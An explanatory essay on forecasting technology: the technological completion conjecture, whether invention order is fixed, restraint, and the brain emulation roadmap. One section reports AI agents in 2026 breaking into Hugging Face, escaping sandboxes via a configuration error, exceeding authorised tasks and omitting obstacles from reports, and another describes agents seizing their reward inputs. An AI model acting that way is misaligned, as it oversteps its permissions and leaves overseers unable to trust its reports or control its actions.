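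A halt in technological progress would not show whether the conjecture is true either. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why nobody has found signs of extraterrestrial civilisations, suggests that technology will eventually reach a fundamental limit, even if present signs of a slowdown prove temporary. But progress would also stop if people had obtained every possible capability. To judge the conjecture after a halt, they would need to know whether any possible capabilities were still missing.

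A long wait becomes evidence only when someone adds a rate. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent confident that people will eventually obtain a certain capability. She also believes that, if they will, it has the same chance h of arriving in any year in which it is still missing. After t years without it, her confidence should be

0.9(1 − h)ᵗ / [0.9(1 − h)ᵗ + 0.1].

| Years without the capability | Confidence if h = 2% | Confidence if h = 0.1% |
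|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 90% |
| 100 | 54% | 89% |
| 200 | 14% | 88% |

Two centuries of failure should nearly convince the first forecaster that the capability will never come, but barely affect the second. The conjecture doesn't specify a value for h, so its defenders can always choose a lower one. A theoretical argument might weaken the conjecture more, for example by showing that every route to some possible capability contains a step that no search could find.

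### Finding out what is possible

To apply the conjecture to a particular capability, a forecaster first needs to know that some possible technology would provide it. Bostrom recommends a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science. Researchers use established physics and computer simulation to work out the properties of systems that nobody can yet build. They may also study how people could get from present tools to the tools needed to build those systems.

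*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, which uses another of Drexler's names for such work, gives an early example. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that known physical law should allow someone to write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Bostrom notes, however, that researchers had studied molecular nanotechnology in considerable detail without agreeing on whether it was feasible.

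The same article extends the method to machine intelligence, starting from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI works out the consequences of every possible action in every computable universe, with more weight on simpler universes. It adjusts the weights based on its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers study finite variants.

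In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent based on AIXI would seize control of their own inputs to maximize their reward. The article compares these agents to laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains and stopped eating. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid this if it starts with some knowledge of its environment and pursues a goal defined in terms of its own model of the world instead of a reward signal.

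These results describe how certain machines would behave if built, but they don't establish that the machines are possible in Bostrom's sense, which includes material constraints. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to examine. A data centre doing 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second would need about 10⁷⁹ seconds to spend one operation on each. An approximation of AIXI that samples the possibilities can play Pac-Man, but some experts doubt that such approximations are a promising way to reach human-level AI.

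### Do beliefs about history carry the forecast?

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly about history and technological change, and much less about the technology itself. They say everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead we can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They hold that science cannot prove any of the answers.

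They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They distinguish strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who regard the transformation as inevitable, from weak ones, who regard it as likely. They place Bostrom's 2009 paper in the weak group and suspect that the strong view influences the weak one indirectly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, but many of those experts may have shared Kurzweil's outlook.

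Fisher and Severini acknowledge that sceptics also depend on beliefs about history. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

Part of the criticism applies to the conjecture, which assumes that research will continue and that no possible capability will prove too difficult. These are beliefs about the very long run, and no experiment can confirm them. But Fisher and Severini attribute to Bostrom the condition that current trends continue indefinitely, which is more than the conjecture needs. It requires that progress not fade away, but it doesn't require exponential growth or a time frame.

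The best reply is that engineers can check whether a particular design is possible without any theory of history. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed, about 19 years ahead, that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay communications almost worldwide.

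Epoch AI concedes that it selected these successes and that the failures might make the record look worse. Its reply also addresses only whether a technology is possible. Tsiolkovsky's equation did not imply that anyone would pay for a rocket, and confidence that people will build whatever is possible still rests partly on beliefs about history. Fisher and Severini call the arguments for a transformation difficult but "not impossible", especially in the weaker form.

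### Adding dates

Epoch AI proposes a way to estimate how soon advanced AI could deliver other technologies. Many people expect molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years of the automation of AI research. Epoch AI finds rapid improvement in AI itself plausible, but observes that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the other technologies are to develop. It recommends three steps:

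1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI workforce is like, including its abilities, numbers and speed, and what machinery it can control.
3. Estimate how long that workforce would need, or what resources.

A simple version of the third step might be

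completion date = W + L/(N × s) + E,

where W is the year in which the workforce becomes available, L is the number of years of expert labour required, N is the number of AI workers and s is their speed relative to a human expert. E is the number of years taken by experiments and construction that the workers can't speed up. Suppose W is 2035, L is ten million, N is one million and E is six. At human speed the technology is ready in 2051, and at ten times human speed in 2042. At a hundred times human speed it is still not ready until early 2041, because the experiments and construction take six years regardless. The formula also assumes that a million workers can divide the labour perfectly, which makes all three dates optimistic.

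Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such work. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks. Economists have estimated how AI might affect total output, but Epoch AI considers output a poor guide to when a specific technology will arrive.

One objection is that nobody can model a machine far more intelligent than people. Epoch AI answers that modelling a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts is a useful start. If those systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. If they couldn't, smarter systems still might, but people could then debate which abilities the smarter systems would need.

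Epoch AI says the work is more about finding a plausible engineering pathway than predicting exactly when a technology will exist. Giving a calendar date also requires a value for W, the year the AI workforce arrives, which must come from a separate forecast of machine intelligence.

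## The 2025 claim that the order of inventions is fixed

Bostrom's conjecture leaves open the order in which people obtain capabilities. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of the start-up Mechanize, argue that people will invent much the same things "in roughly the same order" whatever they choose now. They conclude that machines will eventually do all human work and that people can only decide how soon.

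Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers and wants to automate whole jobs. The essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to join the company. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the three founders stand to gain if engineers and investors believe it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
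2. Once the prerequisites of an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
3. Separate societies with similar problems arrive at the same technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Physical constraints and economic incentives therefore fix roughly what people invent, in what order and in what way.
5. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, restrictions may delay it but can't prevent it.
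6. A machine can in principle do any task, and machines that need no human help will outcompete machines that do.
7. The full automation of work is therefore inevitable.

Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to illustrate the competitive advantage of full automation. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once. The example shows that full automation is easier to scale up, but not that a robot would be cheaper for every job or when it would become cheaper.

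Full automation could be inevitable even if the order of inventions were not fixed, since many different sequences might end with machines that do every job. A fixed order could also end before full automation, if automating the last few jobs costs more than paying people to do them. Forecasters could use a fixed order to work out what comes next, but they would have to know it, and Barnett and colleagues don't list the inventions between today's AI and full automation.

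### How much dependencies settle

Dependencies rule out some orders and leave others open. Suppose there are five inventions, A to E. If none depends on another, people could make them in 120 different orders. If B depends on A and C depends on B, 20 orders remain, because D and E can come at any point.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Luke Drago gives the example of cyber attack and cyber defence. Both depend on the internet, but he sees no reason why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that act for individual users, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute too.

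Barnett and colleagues could answer that incentives determine which of the remaining orders occurs. However, incentives change with prices, laws and wars, and people can change some incentives deliberately. For example, a government that funds D before E may get D first.

### Whether the telephone needed the microphone

Dependencies can also be hard to identify, even in hindsight. Takahashi gives the example that nobody would have developed the telephone without the microphone. He is right if "microphone" means any transmitter, the part that turns a voice into a varying electric current, but only because the transmitter is a component of the telephone and inventors developed the two together.

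When Alexander Graham Bell first sent intelligible speech by wire, in March 1876, his transmitter was a needle dipped in acidified water. The voice moved the needle up and down, which changed the electrical resistance. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, used a magnet and a coil instead. The speaker's voice alone had to generate the current, so the signal was weak. That year, Thomas Edison and Emile Berliner developed transmitters in which the voice controlled a current from a battery, and in 1878 David Hughes demonstrated a similar device, which he called a "microphone".

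If Takahashi means this last kind of device, the telephone came before the microphone. There were several ways to build a working telephone, so losing one would not have prevented its invention. Clear long-distance calls did require better transmitters, but a forecaster in 1875 who thought every telephone needed a better transmitter would have predicted too late a date.

### What simultaneous invention shows

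Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on inventions that different people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers describing almost identical telephones.

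These cases are good evidence that most inventions don't depend on one person. Without Hall, the world would still have had Héroult's process. The cases are weaker evidence that the order of inventions is fixed, because the inventors in each pair could draw on the same earlier inventions. Making aluminium this way takes a great deal of electricity, which generators had recently made much cheaper. If generators had come 30 years later, cheap aluminium would probably have come later too, perhaps again from two inventors.

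The cases also don't show that invention always follows quickly once it is possible. Whittle applied for a patent on his jet engine in 1930, but the British Air Ministry showed little interest and he lacked the money to build it, so he didn't run his first engine until 1937. With earlier funding, Britain might have had a jet engine several years before Germany. The telephone is also a doubtful example of independent invention, because historians still dispute whether Bell learned of Gray's liquid transmitter before he tested his own.

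Barnett and colleagues quote a more general claim by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who called independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. The words "in principle" matter because Merton included discoveries that other researchers were about to make when they learned somebody had beaten them to it. His claim also concerns only the discoveries people made.

A simple model shows how little this reveals about inventions that nobody made. Suppose that, over some period, an average of μ inventors independently arrive at each possible invention, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events. Then

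chance that nobody makes it = e^(−μ)

chance that exactly one inventor makes it = μe^(−μ).

| Average number of inventors, μ | Nobody makes it | One inventor | Two or more | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

With an average of two inventors per possible invention, multiple invention is the dominant pattern, as Merton claimed, but people still miss about one possible invention in seven. The model also keeps the number missed low by giving every invention the same chance. If half of all possible inventions instead attracted four inventors on average and the other half attracted none, about 93 per cent of the inventions made would be multiples, but people would miss just over half of what was possible.

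Barnett and colleagues also use GPT-4 as an example. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like it became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The two-year gap fits their view, but they chose a case in which the invention did arrive. Drago replies that people made modern AI arrive sooner through choices that did not maximise profit. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return.

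### What isolated societies show

Societies that developed without contact offer a better test of whether inventions come in a fixed order. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two had in common, including irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, professional armies and bureaucracies that collected taxes. They compare these similarities to those between the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately but have similar lenses, irises and retinas.

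A list of similarities shows that both societies reached certain technologies, but not that they did so in the same order. Some broad sequences recur, such as farming before cities, but others don't. People in the Old World used carts for roughly three thousand years before anyone there wrote a symbol for zero. Mesoamericans had a zero for more than a thousand years before the Spanish arrived but never used carts. They knew about wheels, as Drago points out, because they put them on toys. The Maya also built long, straight roads.

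The usual explanation for the absence of carts in Mesoamerica is that it had no animals suitable for pulling them. Drago finds this unconvincing, because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and the Inca, who had llamas, used them as pack animals. If the usual explanation is right, it only partly supports Barnett and colleagues, because carts would have lacked a prerequisite, but the order of inventions would depend on which animals happened to live nearby.

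Drago also gives examples of very long delays. The Greeks built a geared machine for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and nobody is known to have built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The method for making Roman concrete was lost for almost two millennia. A forecaster who expected inventions to follow within a few years of their prerequisites would have been badly wrong about both.

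### Whether restraint only delays

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can restrict a technology when a substitute works about as well. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams. They say the better test is a technology with no substitute.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Catholic monarchies imposed licensing and censorship in the 15th and 16th centuries | Protestantism kept spreading |
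| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early 19th century | Smugglers took designs to Europe and the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | States agreed to limit their spread | Nine countries now have them |
| Strong encryption | The United States classed it as a munition in the 1990s | The software spread worldwide and the restrictions collapsed within five years |
| Human cloning | Countries banned it or declined to pursue it | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |

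Printing presses, British machinery and encryption software all existed before governments tried to restrict them, so these cases are evidence about diffusion and only weak evidence about whether people can prevent an invention. Barnett and colleagues also overstate the encryption case when they write that the United States prosecuted developers. The best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended in 1996 without charges.

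Nuclear weapons support their view of invention better than their view of spread. Nobody prevented the first bomb, but the weapons spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Many countries that could build them still haven't, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Treaties, threats and the protection of allies seem to have limited which countries have them.

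Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large competitive advantage. This is reasonable, since a country loses little by waiting when the advantage comes so slowly. But the reply narrows their claim from technology in general to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages.

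The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for this narrower claim in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. Societies compete economically and militarily. Those that adopt powerful technologies grow, win wars or are imitated, while those that refuse lose influence or eventually adopt the technologies too. People may therefore have little choice over long periods when competition is fierce, but much more when it isn't.

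How quickly the advantage grows matters a good deal. If two economies start at the same size, and a new technology lets one grow by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the first is about four times as large after 50 years. If the technology allows growth of 30 per cent a year, the first is 11 times as large after only ten years. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to give this faster kind of advantage. But Dafoe's mechanism selects among technologies that somebody has already developed, so it is better at explaining which technologies last than which come first. It also weakens if all the competitors agree to wait and can check on one another.

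Drago objects that the narrower claim is impossible to refute, because Barnett and colleagues can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and that any they didn't develop lacked one. One way to avoid this problem would be to rate the advantages of many proposed technologies before finding out which ones people developed.

Systematic work on restraint hasn't gone that far, but it makes the record less one-sided. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which people held back from technologies despite apparent incentives to pursue them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the example of vaccines against strep A, bacteria that kill about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), likewise argues that restraint has been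 more common than people usually assume.

Such collections can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that people were tempted to develop. Many of the cases may also turn out to be only delays, but a delay of 30 years is long enough to make most forecasts wrong and to affect many lives.

### Whether people can steer the order

Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. When solar and wind power cost far more than fossil fuels, governments and investors worried about the climate paid for them anyway. Production grew, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and renewables became competitive. He also cites the moon landings, which the United States government funded outside normal economic incentives. He thinks they brought some technologies forward by decades.

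These examples show that people can change which technologies come first, at least when they are willing to spend heavily, but not that people can avoid full automation permanently. Drago hopes for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He argues that such tools have more potential customers, so developers would get more feedback and could improve them faster. He also warns that the opportunity may pass, because people who lose their jobs to machines can no longer pay for tools, and he admits that he can't guarantee success.

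Drago unfairly calls Mechanize inconsistent for recruiting people to bring about something it says is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten full automation, and a company can profit from achieving it first even if everyone will eventually achieve it.

*Water Above the Ocean* makes a stronger objection, though its writer agrees that technology largely determines what a society is like. The essay argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but that how each country became independent still mattered. Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, a slower route to full automation might leave more time for laws and safeguards, even if the end result were the same. The essay also considers the harm caused by delay, such as road deaths that self-driving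 cars could have prevented.

Other critics argue that rare events can change the course of history significantly. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, a nuclear war might have set technology back by decades or centuries.

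A disaster of that kind would change the dates of inventions more clearly than their order, since the survivors would still need lenses before telescopes. It could change the order too, if they had different resources and needs. Chance can also decide who gets a technology first. If Takahashi is right about frozen accidents, a brief lead could become permanent, so two histories with the same inventions in the same order might end with different groups in power.

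### The pauses of 2026

AI companies compete fiercely, and their behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence of how much restraint that competition allows. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it responded. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

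In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

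OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in late September because it wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised tasks or told users what work it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). However, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles it had met. OpenAI released it while still investigating the cause.

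Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones.

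UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter actual wait to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the postponement and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month* reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock-market listing. This may be the same postponement. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had resumed training, but Anthropic had not yet started its next pretraining run.

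Barnett and colleagues could say the pauses fit their view, since each only delayed something. But neither company tried to give up advanced AI, so the pauses can't show whether such an attempt would fail. They do show that a company can stop for days or weeks without a law or treaty, and without waiting for its rivals to stop.

The two companies probably lost little of their competitive position. If a company's capability doubles every four months, halting all progress for 11 days leaves it about 6 per cent below where it would have been, and halting for six weeks leaves it about 21 per cent below. The real losses were probably smaller, because neither company stopped all its research.

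Anthropic's 14-day wait delays progress even less. UNN reports that a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Losing all that help for 14 days would therefore set Anthropic back about seven days, and it can still use its older models in the meantime. A 90-day wait would set it back up to 45 days.

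The pauses did affect the order of some developments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its more secure systems before other work, and Anthropic used its postponement to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Some safeguards therefore came before the next models, which is the kind of steering Drago has in mind, on the scale of a few weeks.

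## Brain emulation: a forecast built from prerequisites

Unlike Barnett and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed the inventions still missing on one possible route to machines with human abilities, whole brain emulation. This means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They wrote their report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute after a May 2007 workshop with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

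An emulation has to reproduce both behaviour and the processes in the brain that cause it. For example, a program that imitates a chess champion's style after studying his games is only a simulation of him, whereas an emulation would calculate each move from a model of his nerve cells.

The roadmap's main hypothesis is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as people can copy a text in a language they can't read. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. They would still need to know enough neuroscience to decide which details to record.

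### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

The work has three parts:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope that shows details of about 5 nanometres.
2. Interpreting. Software aligns the images, traces every nerve cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, where cells pass signals to one another, and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves.
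3. Simulating. A computer calculates the activity of the whole network moment by moment, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how long a scan would take. At this resolution, a human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ points to record. They assumed that only a tenth need the highest resolution, and that 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams, together record 10¹² points a second. Then

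imaging time = 1.1 × 10²⁰ / 10¹² = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years.

Cutting the slices would take another 3.5 years with 1,000 machines, each ten times as fast as the best one in 2008. They thought a microscope with 1,000 beams could exist within ten years.

Interpreting the images was harder to plan. Tracing cells by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre would have taken one person more than 100,000 years of continuous work. Software was expected to take over the tracing. The least understood problem was how to tell from an image what a cell or synapse does. Some synapses, for instance, are "silent" because they lack certain receptors, but they look the same as active ones under an electron microscope.

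### The computing demand at each level of detail

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, from broad functions of the mind down to quantum effects in molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Nobody knew whether any level would be enough. Emulation is feasible only if the details below some scale make no difference to how the brain works. A programmer can emulate an old computer, for example, by tracking its bits and ignoring its voltages.

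The computing demand at each level is roughly the number of parts, times the operations per update of each part, times the updates per second. At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each needs about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, for a total of about 10²² operations per second.

The table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain at normal speed.

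| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
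| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

The dates come from extending past trends. In 2007, $1 million bought about 2.3 × 10¹² operations a second on ordinary computers, and that amount grew tenfold every 6.4 years. Level 4 needs about 5.6 more tenfold increases, which at that rate takes about 36 years and gives a date of 2042. Supercomputers improved faster, tenfold every 3.7 years.

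The published supercomputer dates are about seven years too early for a budget of $1 million. They fit a starting point of 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008. The Roadrunner supercomputer had reached that speed, but it cost about $100 million. The last column uses the price formula in the roadmap's appendix.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century. The correction does not overturn this, since the supercomputer date for level 5 is still 2041. On the trend for ordinary computers, however, reaching level 5 by 2049 would take a budget of $1 billion.

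### Which prerequisite comes last

These dates are for the computer alone. An emulation also needs the scan and the interpretation, so it arrives only when the last of the three is ready. If level 5 is enough and the computer is ready in 2041, but researchers don't learn to interpret scans until 2070, emulation can't arrive before 2070, however cheap computers become. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no year for interpretation, so the roadmap can provide a year before which emulation is unlikely, but not a date for its arrival.

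They note that a tenfold error in the estimated computing demand shifts the date by only about five years. Uncertainty about which level is needed matters much more, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4. That adds 26 years on the corrected supercomputer trend and 45 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

Researchers can partly substitute one prerequisite for another. A coarse model needs less computing power but more understanding, because its designers must know what they can safely leave out. If they don't know, they can include more detail and wait for faster computers. But the extra detail has to come from the scan, and an electron microscope shows little about which proteins and other molecules a cell contains.

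In 2008 the two authors thought the most likely causes of delay were too little computing power and too little money for scanning facilities. They expected money to help less with gaps in neuroscience than with shortages of microscopes and computers. They also noted that people buy computers for many other purposes, whereas few researchers worked on the problems specific to emulation, so progress on those problems was the hardest to forecast.

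### Steady effort and new insight

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish goals that need only hard work and money, which they call "grind", from goals that need new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Studios often release video games late, for example, but seldom absurdly late, even though the work is creative. Insight is much harder to forecast, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

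Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when machines will match human abilities. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Many predictions assumed that such machines would follow once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed. Armstrong and Sotala thought the brain emulation roadmap was one of the few forecasts to argue convincingly that steady work would be enough, without new ideas.

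They promised to support this judgment in a later paper. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats it and adds that grind and insight differ only in degree, but the roadmap isn't among its five case studies. Armstrong also worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, who thank him in the roadmap for his comments, so he was not an independent judge.

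The judgment is more persuasive for scanning and computing than for interpretation. A planner can estimate scanning time by dividing the volume of a brain by the speed of the microscopes, but can't calculate how long it will take to learn to infer a synapse's strength from its shape, because the shape may not contain that information. If it doesn't, more work on the same images won't help, and researchers will need another kind of measurement.

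Armstrong and colleagues are right that the roadmap makes predictions that can be tested along the way. It proposes emulating a simple worm first, then an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. In 2008 the roadmap identified no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists had published its wiring in 1986. By 2025 nobody had built an emulation of it that convinced the field. Computing power can't explain the delay for such a small network, which suggests that researchers don't yet know enough about what the neurons and synapses do.

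### Where the prerequisites stand

Researchers have made progress on wiring diagrams, or connectomes. In 2024 a collaboration published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 another published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. That team had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons in the living mouse, so others can compare structure with function.

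By 2008, the most promising slicing machine had cut blocks no larger than 0.1 cubic millimetres. The mouse team imaged and traced ten times that volume, which is a much bigger achievement than slicing it. A human brain is still about 1.4 million times larger than the volume the team traced.

Most of the cost of mapping a brain now comes from interpreting the images. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors, would cost another $7–21 billion. That is $3–4 per neuron for imaging and $100–300 for proofreading. At the same rate, proofreading a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost $9–26 trillion. If better software cut the work a thousandfold,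 the cost would fall to $9–26 billion, so progress in tracing matters much more than cheaper microscopes.

Scanning is also behind the roadmap's schedule. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain assumes 20 microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume and would need about 300,000 microscope-years at that speed. The 2008 plan allowed about 3,500 microscope-years. It relied on microscopes with 1,000 beams, but the multi-beam microscopes that laboratories can buy for this work have up to 91.

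Computing has kept closer to the forecast. In 2023, $1 million bought 33 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each. Together they do about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For that year, the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers gives about 8 × 10¹⁴, and its formula for supercomputers gives about 10¹⁷. The comparison favours the H100 because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the machine, and some parts of an emulation may need more precise numbers. Even so, a buyer with far more than $1 million can already get enough operations for level 4. The 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips that NVIDIA describes would do 700 times as many operations a second as level 4 needs and about 7 per cent of what level 5 needs, though on 8-bit numbers.

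In the latest review of the field, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The summary reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* lists the core capabilities as recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring and modelling the brain digitally. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped that a detailed scan of a dead brain might provide all the necessary information, with other measurements as a fallback. Recording living brains is now a separate prerequisite, and no one has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain.

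The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data as the bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The 2008 roadmap was therefore half right about what would cause delay, since scanning facilities do lack money but computing power is not currently holding the field back. The 2025 report finds it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, potentially within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many.

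The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". This forecast isn't independent of the review, because the institute employs one of the scientists behind it. The largest complete connectome grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, researchers would map a human brain in about 2106, so an emulation within a few decades would require much faster progress. However, two animals are a poor basis for a trend, and automated tracing could make mapping much faster.

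### Why the delay did not hold back language models

Someone who believed in 2008 that emulation was the only route to human abilities would have expected no machine to write essays or computer programs before about the 2040s. Language models could do both by the early 2020s. The delay in emulation had not held them back, because their developers did not need to scan a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains.

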